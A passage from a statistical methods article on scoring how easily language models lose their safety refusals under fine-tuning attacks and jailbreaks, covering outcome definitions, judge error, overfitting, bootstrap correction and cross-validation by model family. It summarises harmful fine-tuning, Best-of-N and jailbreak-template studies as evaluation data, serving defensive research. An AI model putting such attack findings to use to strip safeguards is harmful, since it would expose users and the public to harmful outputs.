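| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 safety examples | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, as released | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 256 safety examples | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |
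| **Number over 50%** | **6** | **6** | **0** | **1** |

If the event is defined as complying with over half of the requests, every result from full fine-tuning is an event, compared with none from LoRA on 100 examples and one from LoRA on 5,000 examples. Lowering the cut-off to 20%, as in the sample sentence above, would give four events and two non-events in the last column.

The order of the models changes as well. The released Llama looks more robust than the version with 10,000 safety examples after LoRA on 100 examples (2.4% against 11.0%), but less robust after 5,000 (44.8% against 31.2%). Evaluators who chose the amount of fine-tuning data after seeing these results could pick the one that agreed with the score. They should instead use a pilot on the development cohort to find an amount and a cut-off that separate models, and fix both before anyone attacks the models kept for testing.

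A capability limit can distort the outcome when the attack has only one setting. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the three Llamas' scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, by 20% to 25%, but lowered the Qwens' scores by only 4% to 7%. If only runs that lowered the score by no more than 10% counted as successful attacks, all three Qwens would be events and all three Llamas non-events. A fragility score based only on the model's developer would then have an AUROC of 1. TamperBench largely avoids this problem because it can search for gentler settings. With one fixed setting, it is safer to report capability loss alongside the outcome than to apply a limit.

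Alternatively, the outcome can be the smallest number of fine-tuning examples that takes a model's compliance past the cut-off. To find it, the assessor can fine-tune copies of each model on 5, 6, 7 and more examples. The steps need to be small to avoid ties. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, one of the five initially safe models passed 50% at five examples and the other four at ten, so those four were tied.

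A similar outcome is the number of search trials an attacker needs to break the model. If four of 40 randomly chosen settings break a model, an attacker needs about ten attempts on average, but with only 40 trials the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25. This calculation requires random settings, so it doesn't apply to TamperBench's search program, which moves towards settings that work. The number of trials is a suitable outcome for a developer who is about to release weights. A determined attacker can break every model in TamperBench, so the developer's remaining question is how much work it takes.

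A company that only wants to fine-tune a model for its own purposes can restrict the outcome to what happens after harmless training. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with a method called CRL averaged 0.26 after TamperBench's harmless training, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. Both averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks. A score could therefore predict accidental damage well without predicting the effects of malicious attacks.

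### Errors in the outcome

Even a precisely defined outcome can be measured inaccurately. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other harm measures across 48 combinations of model and attack. The changes that tampering caused in StrongREJECT scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the changes in JailbreakBench scores, 0.66 with those in SafetyGap and 0.54 with those in Policy-Eval. Some of this agreement presumably reflects the difference between strong and weak attacks, which any reasonable measure would detect. For a single attack, the measures might agree less about which models are fragile.

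The choice of judge matters even within StrongREJECT. A second judge, which the assessor can run locally, was trained on the first judge's scores but still gives lower ones. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 with the local judge. With a cut-off of 0.7, the model would count as broken only under GPT-4o-mini.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the scoring method from that of the prompts. They gave the prompts from five benchmarks to 13 models and scored every reply with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099), although they call this difference suggestive because the sample was small. One scoring method classified 97% of replies to its own benchmark's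 prompts as unsafe, while the other four classified between 12% and 45% of the same replies as unsafe.

The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks throughout. The three models whose ranks varied most were all fine-tuned for specialist fields, and the rank of one finance model ranged across nine of the 13 places. This is a problem for fragility research, because nearly all its outcomes come from newly fine-tuned models.

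Searching for the worst case biases the measured outcome upward. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that Best-of-N, an attack that may try thousands of variations on a request, owed much of its apparent success to harmless replies that the judge mistook for harmful ones. The paper also compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial prompts and finds the judges only slightly better than chance on average. That result overstates how often judges err in ordinary use, because another judge had already flagged all the replies as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals.

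TamperBench also keeps only the highest result from up to 40 settings. If all 40 settings were equally harmful and each measurement had a random error of 0.03, the highest result would exceed the true value by about 0.065 on average. Rerunning the highest-scoring setting on new requests would remove this bias.

The prompts can also mix different behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a widely used collection of safety tests. On three of its four refusal datasets, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so those datasets do little to distinguish the models. The fourth, HarmBench, measured more than one tendency to refuse. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results better than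 one with a single ability. Reproducing copyrighted text probably depends mostly on what a model has memorised, so a fragility study should leave those items out or count them separately.

Tests that differ more in content can disagree completely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but the worst on the part of R-Judge that tests whether a model recognises harmless records of other agents' actions as harmless. With seven models, the rank correlation between these two measures was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with all 18 it was +0.02. AgentHarm agreed much better with a jailbreak test (+0.72 after allowing for general knowledge), as expected, since both measure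 compliance with harmful requests.

Random errors in the outcome make a score look worse than it is. Suppose p is the share of models recorded as broken that really broke, and q is the share recorded as holding that really held. If the errors have nothing to do with the score, then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1).

If 50 of 100 models break, and the procedure records the wrong outcome for 10% of those that break and 10% of those that don't, then p and q are both 0.9. A perfect score would have an observed AUROC of 0.90, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have an observed AUROC of 0.74. The same error rate lowers the observed AUROC more when breaking is rare. If only 20 of the 100 models break, the procedure records 18 breaks correctly and eight falsely, and the perfect score's observed AUROC drops to 0.83.

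### Keeping the outcome independent of the score

Errors in measuring the outcome can make a useless score look predictive if they correlate with the score. Suppose every model has the same 5% chance of breaking on any one trial. An assessor who knows the scores stops after ten trials on the low scorers, because they are supposed to be robust, but runs all 40 on the high scorers. About 40% of the low scorers and 87% of the high scorers will break. If half the models are in each group, the score has an AUROC of about 0.75, even though the groups differ only in how many trials they received.

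The remedy is blinding. The people who run the attacks should work with coded checkpoint names, use the same number of trials for every model, and see no scores until the outcomes are final. The judge should see only the request and the reply, and so should any human reviewers who settle doubtful cases, where expectations can most easily sway the decision.

The score and the outcome should also use different prompts. The Geometric Fragility Score uses 500 harmful prompts from the public collections AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues rightly used 50 held-out prompts to measure compliance after fine-tuning. If a developer had trained its model to refuse prompts used in both the score and the outcome, the two might agree because of that training, and the buyer might learn nothing about other requests. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, since a reworded version of the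 same request could have the same effect.

If the score depends on a judge, the outcome also needs a different judge. VISAGE, for example, is an average of refusal rates. If its judge mistook one model's long, cautious but compliant answers for refusals, the same judge would probably repeat the mistake after the attack. The score would then seem to have correctly predicted that the model would resist the attack. Having people label a random sample of replies from every model, including replies the judge called safe, would reveal the error.

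## Fixing the score and measuring overfitting

A fragility score can also look predictive because its developers tried many versions and kept the one that best fit their models. Such a score is overfitted. It matches chance patterns in the development cohort and does worse on new models. Collins and colleagues demonstrated the effect with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They built scores for death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten unrelated to the outcome. When they used all the patients, the AUROC was 0.815. When they built scores from samples of only 200 patients and tested each score on its own sample, the AUROC ranged from about 0.7 to almost 1 and was too high on average.

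Fragility cohorts are far smaller than 200. Among the five initially safe models, the Geometric Fragility Score was lowest for Gemma-2-9B, the only one that stayed safe, and highest for Tulu-3, but sorting the five names alphabetically also puts Gemma first and Tulu-3 last.

### Choices open to the developer

Almost every part of a score could have been different. The table lists the main choices for the Geometric Fragility Score.

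| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Layers and their weights | Later layers count more (linearly or exponentially), all count equally, or only the later half counts |
| Prompt set | 500 harmful prompts from three collections and 500 harmless ones from two |
| Prompt format | Raw text, or the model's own chat format |
| Token position | Final token, first token, or the average over all tokens |
| Penalty on the base model's variation | Eight values from 1 to 1,000 |
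| Cut-off | Any score above which a user treats a model as fragile |
| Excluded models | The Qwen3 series; for the fragility test, models that already comply with over 10% of harmful requests |

The four weightings, two formats, three token positions and eight penalties alone make 192 versions of the score.

Some of these choices, such as prompt format, matter a great deal. With raw prompts, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B has the highest score of all 16 models, and its harmful and harmless prompts are furthest apart in a late layer. With chat formatting, they are furthest apart in the first layer, and that separation is the weakest among the eight models compared. Those eight include none of the five initially safe models, because Lee and colleagues restricted the comparison to models that refused between 30% and 90% of harmful requests. It is therefore unknown whether Gemma would still have the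 lowest score in the format people use.

Tuning overfits the score only when it uses the outcomes the score is meant to predict. Lee and colleagues chose the penalty by checking how well a simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They didn't need the fine-tuning results for this, so the choice could not fit the score to them.

When the outcomes guide the choice of score, a few attempts are enough to produce an impressive result. A useless score has a probability of 0.2 of ranking the lone survivor among five models as the most robust. If a developer tries eight independent useless scores, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83. Versions of the same score resemble each other, so the probability for eight versions would lie between 0.2 and 0.83. The probability is higher if the developer can decide afterwards whether a high value means fragile or robust.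 Each score then has two chances, and at least one of eight independent scores succeeds with probability 0.98. Developers have this freedom in practice, since strong separation counts as good in the Alignment Quality Index and mostly as bad in the Geometric Fragility Score.

Larger cohorts reduce the problem but don't remove it. With ten fragile and ten robust models, the best of eight independent useless scores would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on average. With 50 of each, it would be about 0.58.

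### Freezing the score

The developer should settle as much as possible before attacking any model:

1. Write down every choice in the table, along with the event and the direction of the score. Each choice should be either a fixed value or a rule that a program can apply, such as "use the penalty with the highest classifier accuracy".
2. Publish a dated copy of the code and the prompt lists. A formula is not enough, as the mismatch between the printed formula and the printed Geometric Fragility Scores shows.
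3. Attack the development cohort, and let the program make any choices that depend on the outcomes.
4. Estimate how much those choices have flattered the score.
5. Report how many versions were tried, including the abandoned ones.

Such a plan can be very specific. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) preregistered every rule for drawing a conclusion from an estimate, including how close two methods had to be to count as equivalent.

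Even with a written plan, published results can influence how someone designs a score. For example, a designer who has read that Gemma-2-9B kept some of its refusals may favour a formula that explains this. Models with published results therefore belong in the development cohort and are poor evidence in a later test.

### Estimating optimism by bootstrap

Optimism is the amount by which a score's performance on its development cohort exceeds its performance on new models of the same kind. The bootstrap estimates it by repeating the whole development process on altered copies of the cohort. The procedure that Collins and colleagues recommend would work as follows for a fragility score:

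1. Develop the score on all the models and measure its AUROC on them. This is the apparent AUROC, A.
2. Draw a resample of the same size from the cohort at random, putting each model back after drawing it. Some models will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Develop the score again on the resample, repeating every choice that used the outcomes.
4. Measure the AUROC of this new version on the resample (R) and on the original cohort (T). The difference, R − T, is the optimism in this resample.
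5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times and subtract the average optimism from A.

As a formula, with B resamples:

corrected AUROC = A − (1/B) × Σ (R_b − T_b), for b = 1 to B

Suppose the best of the 192 versions has an apparent AUROC of 0.85 on 40 models. In the first resample, a different version has the highest AUROC, 0.90, but it scores 0.78 on the original 40 models, so the optimism is 0.12. If the optimism averages 0.10 over 500 resamples, the corrected AUROC is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

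Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. The bootstrap has to repeat the search for the winning version in every resample. A developer who picks the winner first and then resamples only that version will find almost no optimism, because a fixed score's AUROC is about the same in the resamples as in the original cohort. Repeating the search takes little compute, because the developer can compute all 192 scores for every model once and store them in a table. Each resample then only selects rows from the table and needs no new attacks. If the cohort contains closely related models, the developer should draw whole families instead of single models.

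The bootstrap cannot reliably measure overfitting in a tiny cohort. With the five initially safe models, about a third of resamples (0.8⁵ = 0.33) would leave out Gemma, the only survivor, and so have no AUROC. In nearly all the others, the Geometric Fragility Score would have an AUROC of 1 on both the resample and the original five, so the estimated optimism would be zero. Ranking the models alphabetically would give the same result. Every resample comes from the same five models, so if the original ranking was correct by chance, it would also be correct in the resamples.

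Randomly splitting the cohort into development and test sets is no better, because a developer can try new splits until one gives a good result. Collins and colleagues compare this to p-hacking.

### Shrinkage

Overfitting also makes predicted probabilities too extreme. Shrinkage corrects this by pulling them towards the average. The usual method multiplies each predictor's weight by a factor below 1, which can be the calibration slope after bootstrap correction for optimism. If half of all models break and the factor is 0.7, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 82% and one of 10% becomes 18%. This improves the probabilities but not the AUROC.

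Shrinkage is least reliable in small datasets, where developers need it most. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, point out that the shrinkage factor is estimated from the same data as the score. When a score looks excellent by chance, the estimated factor also tends to shrink it too little.

Ebrahim measured the remaining error in a simulation where the true risks were known. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, a form of logistic regression designed for rare events still had a median calibration slope of only 0.72 to 0.75, meaning its predictions were typically too extreme. Neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables did not solve the problem in general. One of them, TabPFN-3.5, avoided overly extreme predictions with 200 patients. But even with 3,000 patients and event rates of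 10% or 30%, both it and the regression gave nearly correct probabilities in only 63% to 83% of samples.

### How many models development requires

Riley and colleagues replace rules of thumb for sample size with four calculations and take the largest answer. They calculate how many cases are needed to estimate the overall event rate, and how many are needed to limit the average error of the predicted probabilities, the shrinkage required, and optimism about the overall fit.

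The first calculation doesn't involve a score at all. To estimate an event rate p to within a margin δ, with 95% confidence, a study needs

n = (1.96/δ)² × p(1 − p).

Estimating a rate of 0.5 with a margin of 0.05 requires 385 independent models. With 40 models, the margin would be about 0.15, so if 20 of them broke, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.35 and 0.65.

The calculation for shrinkage depends on the number of candidate predictors, P, and on how much of the outcome they explain:

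n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here S is the target shrinkage factor, usually 0.9, and R² is a measure of fit that cannot exceed 0.75 when half the models break. The table gives the number of models needed if R² reaches 15% or 50% of that maximum. Riley and colleagues use 15% as a cautious assumption in one example, while 50% would be a very good score.

| Candidate predictors | 15% of the maximum | 50% of the maximum |
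|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 19 |
| 5 | 375 | 93 |
| 10 | 749 | 186 |

Candidate predictors count even if the developer later drops them, so a developer who tries eight quite different measures and keeps one has used eight candidates. A classifier trained directly on activations has thousands of candidates at every layer. Riley and colleagues also warn that machine-learning methods may need over ten times as many events per predictor as ordinary regression.

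Nobody has 385 independent models, and a fragility study will probably have a few dozen at most. The score's developer should therefore use one predictor, or perhaps two, chosen from theory or from data that don't include the outcomes. Shrinkage should be strong and fixed in advance, because a few dozen models are too few to estimate how much is needed. Claims should also be modest. If 20 models break and 20 hold, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.94, even for an untuned score. That could support a claim that the score ranks models better than chance, but not that a particular model has a 30% risk.

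### Predicting jailbreaks from similar models

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses a larger cohort for an easier problem, predicting how often a model already gives in to adversarial prompts. The researchers sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, dropped three models with incomplete replies, and tried to predict the jailbreak rates of the other 79. Their main judge counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases. On a subset of the prompts, this judge gave an average jailbreak rate of 51%, compared with 23% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, although the two judges ranked the models similarly.

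Their method relies on what they call behavioural geometry. Each model answers the same small set of test prompts, or probes, and a separate program turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies get similar lists. The distance between two models is the typical distance between their replies to the same prompt. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then places the models as points in an eight-dimensional space, preserving these distances as closely as possible. The method predicts a new model's jailbreak rate from its position among models with known rates.

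The obvious alternative is to count how many of the same probes succeed. Helm and colleagues compared the two methods, and a weighted mixture of them, over 200 random splits of the models into 50 for training and 29 for testing. One task was to find the most susceptible quarter of models. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the susceptible models with few false alarms. A random ranking would get about 0.25, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

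With five probes, geometry scored 0.67 and direct counting 0.59. With 50 probes the mixture reached 0.94, but by then the direct count had 84% of the weight. The mixture's average error in the predicted jailbreak rate was 0.052 lower than direct counting's with five probes, 0.024 lower with ten and only about 0.003 lower with 50. A direct count of 50 replies is typically off by around 0.05, so the geometry removed perhaps a twentieth of the error. The geometry is useful when an assessor can run only a handful of prompts.

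Even these gains may not carry over to a new developer's model, because a random split usually leaves models related to the test models in the training set. Five providers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Qwen) account for 50 of the 82 models, and the collection includes three versions of GPT-4o. When one of those three is in the test set, at least one of the others is in the training set 87% of the time. Splitting by provider could still put related models in both sets, because the collection includes one DeepSeek model and one NVIDIA model built on Meta's Llama.

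Work on predicting ordinary benchmark scores suggests that a predictor's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how closely the test models resemble those used to build it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) kept only one setting of each model, because near-duplicates would have made prediction trivial. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that newer models on one leaderboard were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever method selected the benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) tested predictors on models unlike those used to build them, and all but one of the more elaborate methods did worse than averaging a random sample of questions.

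There is some evidence that the geometry reflects more than which developer made each model. Helm and colleagues also looked for the best defence for each model, where a defence was a single example of a refusal placed before the user's prompt. Using the best defence from the nearest model in the geometry lowered the jailbreak rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one from a model by the same developer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, the gap shrank to about one point. Harmless probes also predicted jailbreak rates about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, as one would expect if the method partly detected the general style of a developer's models.

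Another experiment changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. Gemma-3-4B's jailbreak rate ranged from 22% to 80% across 100 system prompts. So for adversarial prompts, the frozen specification has to include the system prompt as well as the checkpoint. None of these experiments tests whether a model's refusals survive further training.

### Simple predictors to beat

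A new score should do better than predictors that cost almost nothing. Helm and colleagues set a good example by including the average rate of the same provider's models and a direct count. A fragility study needs at least four such comparisons:

- **Family average:** how often the model's relatives in the development cohort broke. For a model from a new family, this becomes the average over all models.
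- **Current refusal rate:** how often the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. This was nearly enough to reproduce the VISAGE ranking.
- **Model size:** the number of parameters, with the direction fixed in advance. In TamperBench, the larger Qwen3 base models gave more harmful answers after attack, but someone could just as easily have guessed the opposite.
- **A short direct test:** a small version of the attack itself, such as fine-tuning a copy on five examples.

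The developer should test the score and these predictors on the same models, against the same event, and report the differences with confidence intervals. The table shows this comparison for the five initially safe models, but without the intervals. The event is full compliance after 200 harmless examples. The family average is missing because none of the other four models is from Gemma's family.

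| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geometric Fragility Score | 1.00 |
| Alphabetical order | 1.00 |
| Compliance after five harmless examples | 0.88 |
| Model size (smaller means more fragile) | 0.75 |
| Compliance before fine-tuning | 0.50 |

There are only four pairs of a fragile and a robust model, so each pair changes the AUROC by 0.25. The Geometric Fragility Score beats model size by one pair and the five-example test by half a pair, because of a tie between Gemma and Qwen-2.5-14B.

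## Testing on model families the score has not seen

A score can pass every internal test and then fail on models from another developer. The Epic Sepsis Model failed in a similar way in medicine. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, built it to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552).

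Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the gap to Epic's use of billing codes alone to identify sepsis, which the researchers considered too imprecise. The model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor may also have contributed, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

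*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external tests of the Epic sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

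Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version in the same systems. But the health systems needed different cut-offs. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, although each had tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore miss many cases or raise many false alarms. A company that set a fragility cut-off on Llama models and applied it to Gemma models would run the same risk.

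### Why a score does better in some families

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons to expect such variation: patients differ between places, ways of measuring them differ too, and both change over time. One external test therefore shows only how a score performs in one place at one time. Good results in dozens of places would be reassuring, but would not guarantee that the score works in the next one.

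Measurement already varies between model families, because each has its own chat format, which can change the Geometric Fragility Score a great deal.

A score can also learn to recognise where a case came from. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and healthy hips from similar patients, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and other details of how the hospital handled the scan, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the network's apparent performance came from information about the patient and the hospital.

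A fragility score could likewise do no more than identify a model's family. Suppose eight of ten models in family A break and two of ten in family B. A score that gives every A model 0.8 and every B model 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 20 models. Its AUROC within each family is 0.5, because every model in the family gets the same score. Since the score depends only on whether a model belongs to A or B, it gives no useful prediction for a model from family C.

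But AUROC can be lower in a new family even when the score still works, because similar cases are harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 scores for heart disease on new patients, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of that fall to the new patients being more alike. Models from one family are also likely to resemble each other, so an assessor should report the spread of scores and outcomes within each family alongside the AUROC.

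### Leaving out one family at a time

Developers can look for these problems before they have any new families to test. The method is internal-external cross-validation, which Collins and colleagues recommend whenever data come in clusters. For a fragility score it has five steps:

1. Assign every model to a family by its pretraining lineage, before anyone sees the outcomes.
2. Set one family aside and rebuild the score on the others, repeating every choice that used the outcomes, as in the bootstrap.
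3. Apply the rebuilt score to the family set aside, and record its discrimination and calibration with confidence intervals.
4. Put that family back, set aside the next, and continue until every family has had a turn.
5. Combine the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, a weighted average that allows the score's true performance to differ between families.

The developer then builds the final score on all the families. Steps 2 to 4 therefore test the procedure that produced the score rather than the final score itself, which still needs an external test. Random splits, such as those Helm and colleagues used, cannot replace these steps because they can put models from the same family in both the training and test sets.

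The third step can fail because an AUROC can be calculated for a family only if some of its models break and others hold. Large hospitals rarely have this problem, but Lee and colleagues' five initially safe models come from three families, none of which contains both outcomes after 200 examples, so cross-validation by family would produce no AUROCs.

An assessor can use a more detailed measure than whether each model broke, such as the compliance rate or the number of fine-tuning examples needed to break it, and check whether the score ranks the models within each family correctly. The assessor can also compare the number of failures the score predicted for a family with the number that occurred, which works even if every model broke.

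Pooling the left-out predictions from all families into a single AUROC is less satisfactory, because the predictions come from slightly different versions of the score and the result mixes two abilities. A company choosing between a Llama and a Qwen needs a score that ranks models from different families, while a developer choosing between its own checkpoints needs one that ranks models within a family. Reporting the two abilities separately requires no additional attack results.

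### How alike related models are

The number of families in a study depends on what counts as a family, which in turn depends on how similar related models are. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in 150 models that had all received the same safety training.

Chang and colleagues started with 25 data recipes, which are different selections of text for pretraining. For each recipe, the public collection DataDecide provides three base models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text. These differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

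Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge model recorded how often the tested model failed to refuse each prompt. The resulting list of 3,212 rates is the tested model's vulnerability profile. The table gives the average correlation between two models' profiles, corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
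|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Even unrelated models have a correlation of 0.779, partly because they all tend to refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks, so it is more useful to compare the rows. Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order of the three rows was the same for all 25 recipes. A similar gap between the first two rows appeared in smaller models, with different safety data, and when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies by hand.

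Pretraining runs with the same random seed can differ almost as much as runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the weights drifted apart because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. After safety training, pairs of models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. A developer who retrains a model with the same data and settings should therefore treat the result as a new checkpoint, and score and test it again.

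How often a model breaks and which prompts break it follow different patterns. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in average vulnerability across the 150 models to the data recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16% to 59%), and 19% to the order of the safety-training examples (11% to 37%).

This second result matters more for a fragility score, which usually predicts a rate of compliance over many prompts. The shares also work as correlations. In average vulnerability, two models that share only a data recipe correlate at about 0.49, and two that also share a pretraining run correlate at about 0.49 + 0.32 = 0.81. So models built on one base model are close to a single case, and separate pretraining runs on the same data are still far from independent.

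Results from one checkpoint are also a poor guide to how related models will behave. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the six-model averages for those recipes in 23.4% of comparisons. Rankings of attacks were even less stable. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model from the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a second model 25.3% of the time if the models came from different runs, and 2.2% of the time if they came from the same run. If the event is defined by a single jailbreak template, models related to the tested one are therefore likely to give different results.

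These figures come from small models with one architecture and one method of safety training, and all the attacks were prompts, not fine-tuning. The judge also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, but a check against human labels reduced this to 28%. Commercial families differ in their safety training as well as their data, which should make models in the same family more alike relative to models from other families. But a commercial family often includes models of very different sizes, which should make them less alike. A within-family correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable working figure, but an assessor with enough models should estimate the correlation from the outcomes.

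### Distilled, merged and derived models

Many released models are related to models in more than one family, so the safest rule is to exclude from the development set any model with a known link to the family being tested.

| Type of model | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, compressed or hardened version of a base model | In the base model's family, whoever released it |
| Another size or generation from the same developer | In the developer's family, though less closely related |
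| Merged model, which combines the weights of two or more parents | In the family of every parent |
| Distilled model, which learns from another model's answers | In the family of its starting weights and in that of its teacher |

Under this rule, Vicuna counts as a Llama and Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B as a Mistral. The five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in TamperBench also count as Llamas, so they add no new family, but they are useful for testing whether a score detects a defence.

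Distilled models are harder to assign to a family. DeepSeek, for example, has released models that it made by training Llama or Qwen models on answers from its own large model. If an assessor groups all linked models together, these few models join Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek into a single family. Leaving the linking models out of the main analysis is usually better, because it keeps the three families separate. The assessor can then score the linking models separately, which may show whether a distilled model's fragility resembles that of the model it started from or that of its teacher.

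Developers do not always disclose a model's origins, but vulnerability profiles might help identify them. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of their 75 pretraining runs and tried to find its sibling among 75 candidates. They found the right one every time using full profiles, and 98% of the time using 50 randomly chosen prompts. An assessor who finds nearly identical profiles in two supposedly unrelated models should suspect a common base. But the siblings in this test had the same safety training, so the method may miss a relationship between models that were fine-tuned differently.

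### How much information related models carry

Statisticians use the design effect to work out how much information a clustered sample contains. If each family has m models and the outcomes of two models in the same family have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative. For example, 21 models in three families of seven, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, have a design effect of 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, so they are as informative as about five independent models.

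Adding more models from the same families soon stops helping. With three families and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models cannot exceed 3/0.5 = 6, however many models are tested. Spreading the same 21 models over seven families would double the effective number from about 5 to 10.5.

The next table gives the results of the calculation for the model sets described earlier. When families differ in size, m is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of models.

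| Set of models | Family sizes | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal families | 7, 7, 7 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Seven equal families | 3 each | 15.0 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| TamperBench | 11, 8, 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Ranked by the Geometric Fragility Score | 6, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Initially safe models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned | 3, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

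TamperBench includes more models than the set ranked by the Geometric Fragility Score, but it provides less evidence about models in general because 19 of its 21 models are Llamas or Qwens. Its purpose is to compare attacks and defences, so this is not a criticism of it.

The formula is exact for averages, such as the share of models that break, but only a guide for an AUROC. Comparisons within families can be quite informative if every family contains both fragile and robust models, but related models add little if either all or none of the models in each family break.

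### How precisely a study can measure AUROC

Even with fully independent models, small studies give very imprecise AUROCs. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Closed-Form Solutions for Estimating Sample Size*, work from a formula by the statistician Robert Newcombe. If C is the AUROC, N the number of models and φ the share that break, the standard error is the square root of

C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / (N² × φ(1 − φ))

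For ten fragile and ten robust models and an AUROC of 0.80, the expression in square brackets is 6.5. The squared standard error is 0.16 × 6.5/100 = 0.0104, so the standard error is 0.102. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC.

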